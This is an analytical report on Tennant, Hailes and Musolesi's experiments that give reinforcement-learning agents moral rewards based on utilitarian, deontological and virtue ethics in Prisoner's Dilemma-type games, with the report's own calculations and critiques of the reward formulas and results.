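# Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi's Moral Rewards for Reinforcement Learning Agents

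## How moral theories were turned into rewards

Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi are computer scientists at University College London (Musolesi also works at the University of Bologna). Since 2023 they have published a series of experiments with artificial agents that learn by trial and error and are rewarded for acting morally instead of for winning. The researchers take their definitions of moral behaviour from three traditions in ethics. Utilitarianism judges an act by the total welfare that results, deontology by whether the act keeps to a duty, and virtue ethics by the character of whoever performs it. The agents play simple games with each other, with selfish agents and with agents that have a different morality, and the researchers study who cooperates and who takes advantage of whom.

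In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the 2023 conference paper that opened the series, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi start from the worry that an AI system designed with one type of morality will meet others with different principles, and could exploit them or be unable to defend itself. Tennant's wider ambition, according to the Future of Life Institute's profile *Liza Tennant*, is to build moral alignment into the core of AI systems.

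*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), found that researchers seldom compared agents built on rival moral theories in this way. They generally compared their ethical agents with agents that had no ethics.

Earlier researchers had already rewarded agents for something other than their own score. Edward Hughes and colleagues gave agents an aversion to unequal outcomes in 2018, and in 2020 Kevin McKee and colleagues trained populations whose members differed in how much weight they put on other players' rewards. According to Tennant and colleagues' summary, the inequity-averse agents were exploited when they met other types of agent, while agents from mixed populations learned more robust strategies. Both projects dealt only with preferences about how rewards are distributed among players, and neither included an agent that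 follows a rule regardless of the outcome.

### The game and the learner

Most of the experiments use the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best known of the social dilemmas, which are games where each player has a reason to act in a way that leaves the group worse off. Two players move at the same moment, without talking. Each can cooperate, which serves both, or defect, which serves or protects oneself. These are the points in the 2023 version, with the agent's own points first:

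| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player always earns one more point by defecting than by cooperating: 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects. Tennant and colleagues attribute the temptation to get 4 points to greed, and the wish to avoid getting only 1 to fear. If both players act on these motives, they each get 2 points instead of the 3 they would have earned by cooperating. If only one defects, that player exploits the other. In the repeated version, the same two players meet repeatedly, so a player can punish a past defection or try to encourage the other to cooperate.

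The agents learn by Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward of each move in each situation. A situation, in the 2023 set-up, is simply what both players did in the previous round. There are four of those and two possible moves, so everything an agent has learned fits into a table of eight numbers. After every round the agent corrects one of them:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

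Here s is the situation, a the agent's move, R the reward that followed and s′ the new situation. The "max" term is the table's current estimate for the best move in s′. The expression in square brackets measures surprise, which is how good the round turned out to be, including future prospects, minus the table's earlier estimate. The agent adjusts its estimate by a fraction α of that surprise, and the researchers set α at 0.01. The other constant, γ, which they set at 0.90, discounts future rewards, so a point in the next round counts for 0.9 and a point in the round after that for 0.81.

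Every agent's table started with only zeros. If an agent then defects against a cooperator and collects 4 points, its estimate for defecting in that situation rises from 0 to 0.04. Training consists of thousands of such updates. The agent makes some of its moves at random, so that it tries both options, and otherwise plays the move with the higher estimate. The share of random moves, called the exploration rate, began at 100 per cent and fell steadily to zero over the 10,000 rounds of a game.

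The rule does not specify what R should be. For the Selfish agent, R is the game reward, the points that the agent itself gets from the payoff table. For the moral agents, the researchers replace this with a moral reward, a number computed from a moral rule. They call the game reward "extrinsic" and the moral reward "intrinsic", terms from the psychology of motivation. The rest of the learning procedure stays the same.

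A moral agent receives only the moral reward, so its own points matter only as far as the moral formula uses them. If an agent is rewarded for cooperating, its reward does not reflect the 2 points it has just lost to a cheat. A person facing the same dilemma has to weigh the extra point against conscience, but these agents have no such temptation to overcome. In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, a survey and manifesto, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) note that a designer could combine the two kinds of reward so that an agent pursues its task and its morality together. They kept the two rewards separate in the 2023 experiments.

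### Four formulas

The 2023 paper defines four basic moral rewards. The table shows each one for a single round, with the labels Tennant and colleagues give it.

| Agent | Moral reward for one round | Based on | Source of the morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | own points + other's points | consequences | external or internal |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the other's last move was to cooperate; otherwise 0 | a norm | external |
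| Equality | 1 − (gap between the two players' points ÷ sum of their points) | consequences | internal |
| Kindness | +5 for cooperating; otherwise 0 | a norm | internal |

The Deontological rule represents conditional cooperation, the norm of cooperating with those who cooperate, which economists have documented in people. The Equality formula is a two-player version of the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. Equality and Kindness both represent virtue ethics, each through a single virtue.

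Some of the rewards depend on consequences, here the points that both players receive, while others depend on whether the agent's move fits a norm. A Deontological or Kindness agent therefore needs to know only the moves, but a Utilitarian or Equality agent has to know what the other player earned. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), which cites the 2023 paper, takes up that requirement in its subtitle, "Cooperation without Observing Others Rewards".

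The other distinction is between a morality that comes from society and one that comes from the agent's own values. It makes no difference to the mathematics, because the learning rule takes in a number, and a reward of −5 has the same effect whether it stands for public disapproval or a bad conscience. Tennant and colleagues in effect concede this when they label the Utilitarian agent "external/internal".

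One can work out what each reward encourages before running any experiment by putting the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma into the published formulas. All the figures below come from this calculation. The Deontological reward has two columns because it depends on what the other player did in the previous round.

| Agent's move, other's move | Selfish | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness | Deontological, after other cooperated | Deontological, after other defected |
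|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| cooperate, defect | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| defect, cooperate | 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| defect, defect | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

Defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 point and lowers the other player's by 2, so their combined payoff falls by 1. Cooperating therefore adds 1 to a Utilitarian agent's reward whatever the other player does, just as defecting adds 1 to a Selfish agent's. The Utilitarian agent has no reason to stop cooperating with someone who exploits it, because the exploiter's gain counts fully toward the Utilitarian reward.

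Equality gives the agent the full reward of 1 when both players cooperate or both defect, and 0.4 when either exploits the other. The agent therefore does best by matching the other player, cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. This protects the agent, but it gives no reason to prefer permanent mutual cooperation, at 3 points each, to permanent mutual defection, at 2. Since both players move at once, the agent also has to predict the other's move in order to match it.

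Kindness pays 5 for every act of cooperation and takes no account of the other player whatever.

After the other player has cooperated, the Deontological reward equals the Kindness reward minus 5. After the other player has defected, it is zero for either move. Future rewards don't favor either move, because the agent can always avoid the penalty in the next round by cooperating. Since every entry in the learning table starts at zero, the entries for situations in which the other player has just defected stay at exactly zero throughout training. Always cooperating satisfies this duty perfectly, and so does tit for tat, the fixed strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Which of the two a Deontological agent comes to resemble depends on how the program chooses between two equal numbers. The formula doesn't explain why the agents in the 2023 experiments kept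 cooperating with players who always defected.

The researchers set the penalty and the bonus at 5 to send a strong signal, close to the highest number of points available in any of the games they used. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) report that smaller values did not change the overall results. This is to be expected, because an agent with no other source of reward will rank its moves in the same order whether the bonus is 5 or 0.5. The size would matter if the agent also earned its game reward and had to weigh the two against each other.

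The payoff table matters more. In the 2024 paper, the researchers lowered the two smallest payoffs by a point each, to 0 for the exploited player and 1 for mutual defection. This strengthened the moral reward signal, although the moral theories stayed the same. Cooperating now adds 2 to a Utilitarian agent's reward instead of 1, and the Equality reward for exploitation drops from 0.4 to 0.

### Are these the theories?

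A philosopher would probably object that none of the four formulas is the theory it is named after. The strength of this objection differs for each formula.

The objection is strongest for deontology. Tennant and colleagues count Kant's ethics as norm-based morality, under which they say an act is moral if it does not contradict society's external norms. Kant's own test is whether a person could will that everyone act on the same principle, and rational agents give themselves the law that passes this test. A custom that binds people only because their society has it is close to what Kant argued against. The penalty of 5 that Tennant and colleagues use does not check whether a principle could apply to everyone. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) is closer to Kant. It requires a deontological system to verify, before it acts, that the underlying principle can coherently apply to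 all agents in similar situations. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson take a similar approach in *Taking Principles Seriously*, where they write deontological principles as formulas in quantified modal logic, a formal language for what is possible and necessary.

Conditional cooperation is also an odd choice of duty for a Kantian, because it lapses as soon as the other player defects. On a common reading of Kant, a duty not to exploit people does not depend on how they have behaved. That stricter duty could be written as a reward of −5 for any defection and 0 otherwise. This is the Kindness reward with 5 subtracted from every entry, so it ranks the agent's moves in the same way, yet the 2023 paper classifies Kindness under virtue ethics.

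The Kindness agent gets a bonus for each kind act, which also fits poorly with Aristotle's view of virtue as a settled trait of character that a person acquires through practice and shows across situations. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, raise this objection to reward-based machine ethics in general. They argue that a single number combines many moral considerations and hides the trade-offs between them, and that the mark of a virtue is that it persists when incentives, partners or circumstances change. An agent that is kind because it gets a bonus of 5 for each kind act would fail that test if it kept learning after the bonus was removed.

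Aristotle also held that people become just by doing just acts, so one could regard the bonus as the upbringing and the trained agent's habits as the character. But a learning table with separate entries for each situation is a poor model of character, because what the agent learns to do in one situation need not resemble what it does in the next. The Kindness reward also sets no limit on giving. Aristotle placed virtue between two vices, and he would count giving endlessly to every cheat as a vice of excess rather than as generosity.

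*Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) shows what a closer model might look like. Each agent has three traits (courage, generosity and honesty), each a number from −1 (deficiency) to +1 (excess). The agents live on an island, cross bridges to find food and sometimes fall into the water. An agent tries to rescue a drowning neighbour if its courage exceeds the strength of the current, which varies at random. The same courage value therefore determines what the agent does in both weak and strong currents. Experience then raises or lowers the trait, depending on the agent's definition of flourishing, which may be its own survival or the praise of others.

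Agents in this world could also learn from exemplars, a favourite theme of virtue ethicists. In this optional addition by Stenseke, an agent that met a more successful one with the same goals copied its traits. This did not reliably help, since copying spread whatever traits had made agents successful. It lowered the mean death rate slightly, from 1.84 to 1.80, among agents whose goals mixed selfish and selfless aims, but raised it from 2.22 to 2.29 among agents that sought praise and from 3.04 to 4.08 among selfish agents.

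Stenseke's agents still learn from outcomes, so a critic could say they are really consequentialists. Stenseke answers that outcomes only guide the learning, and that the agent's character produces its actions. This defence is easier to accept for a trait that carries over from one case to another than for a bonus attached to one move.

The Utilitarian formula is the closest of the four to its source theory, because it adds up what happens to everyone in the game. Utilitarians care about welfare, though, and the formula equates welfare with points. Tennant and colleagues explain in the manifesto that a higher payoff means the player prefers that outcome. But preferences only rank outcomes, and the 2023 payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 look like a ranking. Adding one player's ranks to another's makes sense only if the numbers also measure how much each outcome matters to each player.

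If the payoff for exploiting someone were 10 instead of 4, every player would still rank the outcomes in the same order, and defecting would still be the better move for a selfish player in any single round. But the players' combined payoff would be 11 for exploitation and 6 for mutual cooperation, so a Utilitarian agent facing a cooperator would do best to exploit it. Game theorists usually rule out such payoffs by requiring that mutual cooperation give the highest total in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A Utilitarian agent's preference for mutual cooperation therefore depends partly on the payoffs of the game it is set to play.

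Tennant and colleagues write in the 2023 paper that they are "well aware" of how simplified their agents' ethics are, and they offer the work as a starting point and a method that others can apply to further moral systems. They accept that virtue ethics calls for several virtues in one agent, and they built a fifth agent that mixes equality with kindness. They leave for future study the extreme case of a society in which everyone follows the same norm, which they connect with Kant. The manifesto describes the games as "stark simplifications of reality" that still capture the structure of many everyday situations.

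This is a reasonable defence of the method. Anyone can check what a crude formula rewards, while a more faithful one might be too complicated for anybody to trace its effects. But the stated aim was to design rewards that are simplified "yet representative" of the main ethical systems, and the objection is about whether they are representative. One way to answer it would be to write several defensible formulas for each theory and see whether the agents behave alike. The 2024 paper instead kept the same four definitions and added an anti-social opposite for each.

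## Two agents learning against each other

The reward formulas show which move earns an agent more once the other player's behaviour has settled, but in the 2023 experiments both players were learning at once, so neither could count on the other's behaviour staying the same. Tennant and colleagues used six types of agent: Selfish, Utilitarian, Deontological, Equality, Kindness, and a mixed agent that earns rewards for both equality and kindness. They paired each type with itself and every other type, making 21 pairings. Each pair played 10,000 rounds of one game, and the researchers repeated this 100 times with new random seeds and starting situations. Exploration fell steadily to zero during each run, so about half of all the moves were random, but none in the final round were.

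### Greed without fear, and fear without greed

The researchers added two games to the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of which removes one of its two motives for defecting. The agent's own points come first:

| Agent's move, other's move | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| cooperate, defect | 2, 5 | 1, 4 |
| defect, cooperate | 5, 2 | 4, 1 |
| defect, defect | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

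In the Volunteer's Dilemma, also known as Chicken, both players get the lowest payoff if neither volunteers. Players still have a reason to defect out of greed, because defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points instead of 4. But they have no reason to defect out of fear, because a player who expects the other to defect can earn 2 points by cooperating instead of 1 by defecting.

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Defecting against a cooperator now earns one point less than cooperating would, so greed gives no reason to defect. The only reason is the fear that the other hunter will go after a hare.

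Tennant and colleagues judged the results by three measures, each added up over all 10,000 rounds. The first is the total of both players' points. The second is equality, calculated with the Equality agent's reward formula. The third is the minimum, which counts the points of whichever player earned less in each round. All three include the many random moves early in training, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even two players who cooperated on every non-random move would score only about 8,000 out of a possible 10,000 on equality.

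### What the pairs learned

The next table gives the main percentages that Tennant and colleagues report for the final round. "Other moral agents" refers to the Utilitarian, Deontological, Kindness and mixed agents.

| Pairing | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish with Selfish | both defect: 100% | both cooperate: 21% | both defect: 36% |
| Selfish with Equality | both defect: 100% | both cooperate: 34% | both cooperate: 45%; both defect: 42% |
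| Selfish with other moral agents | Selfish exploits: 100% | both cooperate: over 40%; Selfish exploits: 56–57% | both cooperate: over 55%; Selfish exploits: up to 43% |
| Equality with Equality | both defect: 50% | both defect: 40% | both defect: 48% |
| Equality with other moral agents | Equality exploits: 15–20% | no clear figure | both cooperate: 83%; Equality exploits: 13% |
| Other moral agents with each other | both cooperate: 100% | both cooperate: 100% | both cooperate: 100% |

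The figure is missing because a sentence in the paper is ambiguous. The researchers write that a Selfish "or" Equality agent exploited the other moral agents in 56–57 per cent of runs of the Volunteer's Dilemma. That fits the Selfish agent, but elsewhere they describe the Equality agent's exploitation as a "small amount".

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. The Utilitarian, Deontological, Kindness and mixed agents never defected, so they did well with each other, but the Selfish agent exploited them in every run. The Equality agent was the only moral agent that protected itself, but it also took advantage of agents that would have cooperated with it.

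Any combination of the four steady cooperators gave the best results on all three measures, in all three games. The Utilitarian agent is rewarded for the players' total payoff, yet it raised that total no further than the Deontological, Kindness and mixed agents did. With only two moves to choose from, agents with four different moral rewards all learned to always cooperate, so games this small cannot show how a utilitarian agent's conduct differs from a kind one's.

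### Why the Equality agent produced less equality

Tennant and colleagues report that the Equality agent did worse on the equality measure than the other moral agents, although that measure was its reward. The loss came from runs in which it exploited a cooperator. Mutual defection didn't contribute, since two players who both defect earn the same. Two agents that always cooperate also earn the same, even if neither is rewarded for equality. But the finding cannot hold against every opponent, because in the Prisoner's Dilemma a Selfish agent and an Equality agent ended up with 2 points each per round, while the other moral agents got 1 point to the Selfish agent's 4.

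To find out why the agent exploited any of its opponents, Tennant and colleagues looked at its last 20 moves against a Utilitarian agent. It always defected in 9 per cent of runs and switched between defecting and cooperating in another 11 per cent, even though cooperating was always its best move, with a reward of 1 instead of 0.4. They found that its estimates had not settled after 10,000 rounds. When they trained it for 50,000 rounds, again lowering exploration gradually from 100 per cent to zero, it learned to cooperate in every run with the Utilitarian, Deontological and Kindness agents.

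The formula may explain why this took so long. The Equality agent does best by matching the other player's move, which it can't do reliably while that player moves at random. In the opening rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating and defecting both earn it 0.7 on average. A difference appears only as the other player becomes predictable, and by then the Equality agent has largely stopped experimenting. The Utilitarian agent doesn't have this problem, because cooperating earns it more from the first round.

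More training would probably not stop two Equality agents from defecting against each other, because mutual defection already gives them the full reward.

Tennant and colleagues discuss slow learning only for the Equality agent, but the Selfish agent seems to have had the same trouble in the two added games, the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. In both games, cooperating and defecting earn it exactly 3 points on average against a player who moves at random. In up to 43 per cent of Stag Hunt runs, it ended up defecting against an agent that always cooperated, which earned it 4 points a round when cooperating would have earned 5. It made the opposite mistake in over 40 per cent of Volunteer's Dilemma runs, cooperating with steady cooperators for 4 points when defecting would have earned 5.

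The researchers also tested each agent against four fixed strategies: always cooperating, always defecting, tit for tat and random play. The results support the same explanation. Against a player who cooperated from the start, the Selfish agent learned to cooperate in the Stag Hunt and to exploit the other player in the Volunteer's Dilemma, as its reward would predict. So unfinished learning probably explains part of the contrast that Tennant and colleagues draw between the Selfish agent's cooperation in the Volunteer's Dilemma and its constant defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

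Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Selfish agent did not always learn to earn the most points it could. It defected against tit for tat in every run and got 2 points a round, when steady cooperation would have earned it 3. The Equality agent and tit for tat ended in mutual defection in half the runs, while most of the moral agents learned to cooperate with tit for tat.

### Less exploration

Another test shows how much the moral agents' success depended on the training schedule. Tennant and colleagues fixed the exploration rate at 5 per cent throughout training and had each type of agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own kind. Pairs of Utilitarian agents now reached each of the four outcomes equally often: mutual cooperation, mutual defection and exploitation in either direction. Equality agents did the same. Selfish pairs ended in mutual defection in only a third of runs, and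 in the rest one agent exploited the other. Deontological and Kindness agents still learned to cooperate.

Tennant and colleagues traced the failures to early experience. The agents raised their estimates quickly at the start and then stayed with whatever they had happened to learn.

The position of zero on each reward scale explains this more simply than any advantage of duties and virtues over calculating consequences. Every estimate starts at zero, and a Utilitarian agent's reward in this game is never below 4, even for mutual defection, the worst outcome by its own standard. Whichever move it tries first therefore soon looks better than the one it has not tried, and with 5 per cent exploration it randomly picks the other move only about once in 40 rounds. The Kindness agent gets no bonus for defecting, and the Deontological agent gets a penalty of 5 for defecting after the other has cooperated,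 so neither is likely to get stuck defecting.

Subtracting 6 from every Utilitarian reward would not change the theory's ranking of outcomes. But mutual cooperation would then earn 0 and every other outcome a negative reward, so an untried move would never look worse than a familiar one. The Utilitarian agent would try both moves early, and it might well learn to cooperate even at 5 per cent.

### Mixing two virtues

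The mixed agent's reward is a weighted sum:

reward = β × equality + (1 − β) × kindness

The equality term is the Equality agent's reward, and the kindness term is 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The weight β runs from 0 (a pure Kindness agent) to 1 (a pure Equality agent).

In the main experiments β was 0.5, which gave equality and kindness equal weight, but the mixed agent behaved almost exactly like the Kindness agent. Kindness had more influence because the choice of move changes the kindness part of the reward by 1 and the equality part by at most 0.6. For example, against a player who always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mixed agent receives a reward of 0.7 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting, so its reward favours cooperating.

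The researchers then varied the weight and reported that only values above 0.8 kept a Selfish opponent from exploiting the mixed agent, which by then behaved like a pure Equality agent. However, they tried only 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. At a weight of 1 the mixed agent is a pure Equality agent, so the test doesn't show how mixtures with weights between 0.8 and 1 behave.

By the formula, a much smaller weight should have been enough, since defecting against a steady defector becomes the better move once β passes 0.625 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, or 0.7 in the Volunteer's Dilemma. At 0.8 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a reward of 0.8 and cooperating gives 0.52. The most likely reason the agent kept cooperating is again the order of events in training. While the Selfish agent still moves mostly at random, the kindness bonus makes cooperation the better choice, and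 by the time defection gives the higher reward, the mixed agent explores much less. A run of 50,000 rounds at 0.8 would test this, and might produce an agent that is kind to cooperators but can still defend itself.

### The Deontological agent and the defector

Some of the results for the Deontological agent are inconsistent. In the main experiment, it always cooperated, and the Selfish agent exploited it in 100 per cent of runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the appendix, it defected in half the runs against a fixed strategy that always defects. Tennant and colleagues explain that its reward "allows it to play randomly against a defector".

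The explanation fits the formula, because neither move brings the agent a reward or penalty after a defection. But by the end of training, the Selfish agent also always defects. The Deontological agent then faces the same situation in both tests, with the same two zeros in its table, so it should behave the same way.

Other figures in the appendix raise the same doubt. Against the constant defector, the Deontological agent defected in half the runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma and of the Stag Hunt. But the researchers write that only the Equality agent ended up in mutual defection in the Volunteer's Dilemma. The Deontological reward doesn't depend on points, so the three games are identical for this agent against a fixed opponent. If it really played at random after every defection, it would also defect in about a quarter of runs against a random player. But Tennant and colleagues report that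 all the moral agents except the Equality agent settled on cooperating against that player.

The cause may be how the program breaks ties. If it chooses at random, the Deontological agent defects half the time against a defector. If it takes the first move on a list, and cooperation comes first, the agent never defects. Two versions of the program with different tie rules would produce both of the reported figures. This is a guess, but readers could check it against the researchers' published code.

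Whatever the cause, neither figure is evidence about deontology, or even about the norm of conditional cooperation. Tennant and colleagues conclude that both norm-based rewards lead agents to cooperate in a way that is easy to exploit. This is right for the Kindness agent, whose reward favours cooperating even with a player who defects. But the Deontological agent's rule sets no duty towards a player who has just defected, so something other than the rule determined how the agent treated such a player.

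Designers can specify that response. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, had already built learning agents that begin by cooperating, try to avoid exploitation and then try to return to mutual cooperation. Tennant and colleagues leave it to later work to study what agents would learn from a norm of punishing defection with defection. Adding this norm to their formula would take one more line, a penalty of 5 for cooperating with a player who has just defected. An agent that learned to avoid both penalties would in effect play tit for tat.

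## Populations of agents that choose their partners

Agents in the 2023 experiments could not change partners, so a Kindness agent paired with a Selfish one had to keep playing it until the run ended, even if the Kindness agent kept losing. In their 2024 paper, Tennant and colleagues put sixteen agents together and let each one choose its partner. In principle, cooperators can then find each other and leave exploiters with nobody to exploit.

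### Partner selection among selfish agents

Two of the three researchers had already seen partner selection work without any moral rewards. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained populations of Selfish agents on a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, which Tennant and colleagues later reused:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
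|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this version, cooperating instead of defecting always lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 3. When agents were paired at random, they learned to defect and kept defecting. When each agent could pick a partner after seeing everyone's last move, they also began by defecting. After about 2,500 episodes they had become good at spotting cooperators and exploiting them. From about 5,000 episodes the exploited agents began to defect in return, since defecting against a defector earns 1 point instead of 0. Exploiters then earned fewer points, and by 10,000 episodes mutual cooperation was the most common outcome. Most agents ended up playing something close to tit for tat.

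Agents that retaliated against a defector were less likely to be chosen next time, because the retaliation went on their own record as a defection. Agents that always cooperated avoided this and for a while earned the most. But Anastassacos and colleagues conclude that cooperation would not have emerged at all without the retaliators.

### Sixteen agents of nine types

Tennant and colleagues used the Selfish agent, the four basic moral agents and four anti-social agents, whose rewards reverse the moral ones:

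| Anti-social agent | Reward for one game | Reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Utilitarian | −(own points + other's points) | Utilitarian |
| Malicious Deontological | +5 for defecting if the other's last move was to cooperate; otherwise 0 | Deontological |
| Inequality | gap between the two players' points ÷ sum of their points | Equality |
| Aggression | +5 for defecting; otherwise 0 | Kindness |

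There were nine populations, one for each type of agent. Each had eight agents of that type and one of every other type. The researchers ran each population 20 times, for 30,000 episodes each time. In an episode, every agent chose one partner, who could not refuse, and each pair played a single game. A popular agent could play many games in an episode, while an agent that nobody chose played only one.

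A table of estimates is impractical for choosing partners, because the last moves of 15 other agents can combine in 32,768 ways. Each agent instead had two neural networks. One estimated the value of choosing each partner, given everyone's last move. The other estimated the value of cooperating and of defecting, given only the last move of the opponent it was about to play. Exploration no longer fell to zero. Throughout training, agents chose 10 per cent of their partners and 5 per cent of their moves at random.

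After each game, the agent that had chosen its partner trained both networks on the same reward. A moral agent therefore learned to choose the partners that brought it the most moral reward, regardless of how they affected its points.

### Who cooperated

Cooperation was highest, at about 70 per cent, in populations with a Utilitarian or Kindness majority. It was about 60 per cent with a Deontological majority, lower still with an Equality majority, and lowest with an Anti-Utilitarian majority.

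These figures depend heavily on the make-up of the populations. When Utilitarian, Deontological or Kindness agents are the majority, ten of the sixteen agents belong to these three types, all of which learned to cooperate almost always. If all agents played equally often, those ten alone would bring cooperation to about 61 per cent. The behaviour of the Selfish and Equality agents is more informative, because their rewards do less to determine it.

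Selfish agents mostly defected. Tennant and colleagues write that these agents' cooperation stayed slightly above a chance level of 5 per cent, but the true chance level is 2.5 per cent, because only half of random moves are cooperative. Among Utilitarian agents, the Selfish agent cooperated more at first, but its cooperation rate fell to about 10 per cent in the second half of training. Only a majority of Equality agents kept it cooperating for longer, at a rate close to 40 per cent.

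Tennant and colleagues conclude that Equality agents can steer a selfish agent towards cooperation. But the Equality agents themselves cooperated only about 40 per cent of the time, and their population was much less stable than the others. It also contained just one Selfish agent, and the published figure is an average over 20 runs. An average of 40 per cent could come from an agent that switches between cooperating and defecting in every run, or from one that cooperates steadily in eight runs and defects in twelve, and only the second pattern would look much like steering.

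Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi suggest that Selfish agents still cooperate sometimes because cooperating gets them chosen more often. In the published algorithm, though, an agent has no direct way to learn this. After each game it records its reward and, as the new state, its opponent's move in that game. Its own move can't have influenced its opponent's, because both players moved at once. If the agent played several games in an episode, it averages what it learns from them, so extra games don't add up to a larger reward. A good record can help it only indirectly, by changing whom it meets later and how they treat it.

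Moral agents generally earned less in the game than Selfish and anti-social ones, and the Deontological agents earned the least. The worse-off player in each game averaged about 1.5 points in the Utilitarian and Kindness populations, but only 0.5 to 1 in most of the others. So partner selection did not benefit the moral agents as it had the selfish agents in the 2019 study.

### Why the Deontological agents chose defectors

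The strangest result is that, in the population with eight Deontological agents, those eight mostly chose the Anti-Utilitarian and Aggression agents as partners, which repeatedly defected against them. The Deontological agents cooperated almost perfectly from early in training, so they would have been ideal partners for each other.

Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the reward. The Deontological rule penalises an agent for defecting against a partner that recently cooperated and never gives a bonus, so the highest reward the agent can get is zero. If it picks a partner that has just defected, it cannot break the rule whatever it does, which makes defectors the safest partners.

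Even a perfectly trained Deontological agent defects by accident in 2.5 per cent of its games, because the training procedure makes 5 per cent of its moves random and half of those are defections. Defecting against a partner who recently cooperated carries a penalty of 5. By this report's calculation, the expected penalty against such a partner is therefore 0.025 × 5, or 0.125 per game, compared with zero against a partner who recently defected.

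That difference is small, but it only pushes the agent away from cooperators. An agent that keeps choosing a cooperator will be penalised about once in 40 games, which lowers its estimate for that partner, while an agent that keeps choosing a defector is never penalised and has no reason to switch. The effect is much stronger at the very start of training, when an agent that still moves at random would lose 2.5 per game against cooperators.

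The Malicious Deontological agent's behavior supports this account. Its reward formula is the Deontological agent's with the sign changed, and it sought out cooperators such as the Deontological and Kindness agents because it could earn its bonus only with a partner that had recently cooperated.

As in the 2023 experiments, the rule does not explain why the Deontological agents cooperated with defectors. A likely cause here is the neural network, which, unlike a table, doesn't keep its estimates for different situations separate. The penalty for defecting after a partner cooperated probably also lowered the network's estimate of defecting after a partner defected, which carries no penalty. If the agents had treated the two moves as equal and chosen at random, a constant defector would have earned 2.5 points a game from them instead of nearly 4.

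The Anti-Utilitarian agent, one of the exploiters, collected many points in this population but little moral reward. Its moral reward is highest when the two players' combined points are lowest, which happens when both defect and get 2 points in total. It avoided the Deontological agents and preferred the Aggression agent. But it could not refuse when the Deontological agents chose it, and their cooperation raised the total to 4.

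### Is it the norm, the penalty or the lack of punishment?

Tennant and colleagues call the behaviour "self-sabotaging" and warn that narrowly defined norms may produce it. The Deontological agents sabotage only their game reward, which they do not learn from, and they do very well by their own moral reward. Still, a designer aiming for a decent agent would not want one that supplies aggressors with victims, so it is worth finding out which part of the design is responsible.

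The same accident rate of 2.5 per cent gives the expected moral reward under several possible rules. These figures are also this report's own:

| Rule | Per game with a recent cooperator | Per game with a recent defector | Preferred partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 for defecting against a recent cooperator (the Deontological agent) | −0.125 | 0 | defector |
| −5 for any defection | −0.125 | −0.125 | none |
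| +5 for any cooperation (the Kindness agent) | 4.875 | 4.875 | none |
| −5 for defecting against a recent cooperator, +5 for cooperating with one | 4.75 | 0 | cooperator |

All four rules are norms, but only the one that Tennant and colleagues used for the Deontological agent favours defectors as partners. It does so because it imposes a duty only towards some players, and the agent can avoid those players and gets no reward for doing its duty towards them. The problem therefore doesn't come from norm-based ethics in general or from the use of penalties, since a penalty for any defection gives the agent no reason to prefer either kind of partner.

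A very small bonus for cooperating with a recent cooperator, anything above about 0.13 points, would make cooperators the better choice and remove the preference for defectors. The reward would express the norm of conditional cooperation equally well with or without this bonus, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the norm itself leads agents to seek out defectors.

A defender of the original formula could reply that it reflects how deontological constraints work. A constraint such as "do not exploit people who cooperate" forbids an act but does not require an agent to look for occasions to comply. That seems right, but few deontologists think ethics consists only of constraints. Kant also recognised a duty to help others, and he counted servility as a failure of duty to oneself. An agent with either of those duties would have some reason not to keep choosing the Aggression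 agent as its partner.

Tennant and colleagues also point out that nobody in the population penalises the exploiters. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023), from the same group, suggests that giving agents the power to punish would not be enough. Its agents, in populations of five, could punish each other after each game. In one version, an agent that punished a defector lost 3 points overall, and in the other it gained 2. The agents learned to cooperate in every set-up where they gained points by punishing defectors. Where they lost points, they did not learn to punish, and cooperation failed, even when they had public reputations and could choose their partners.

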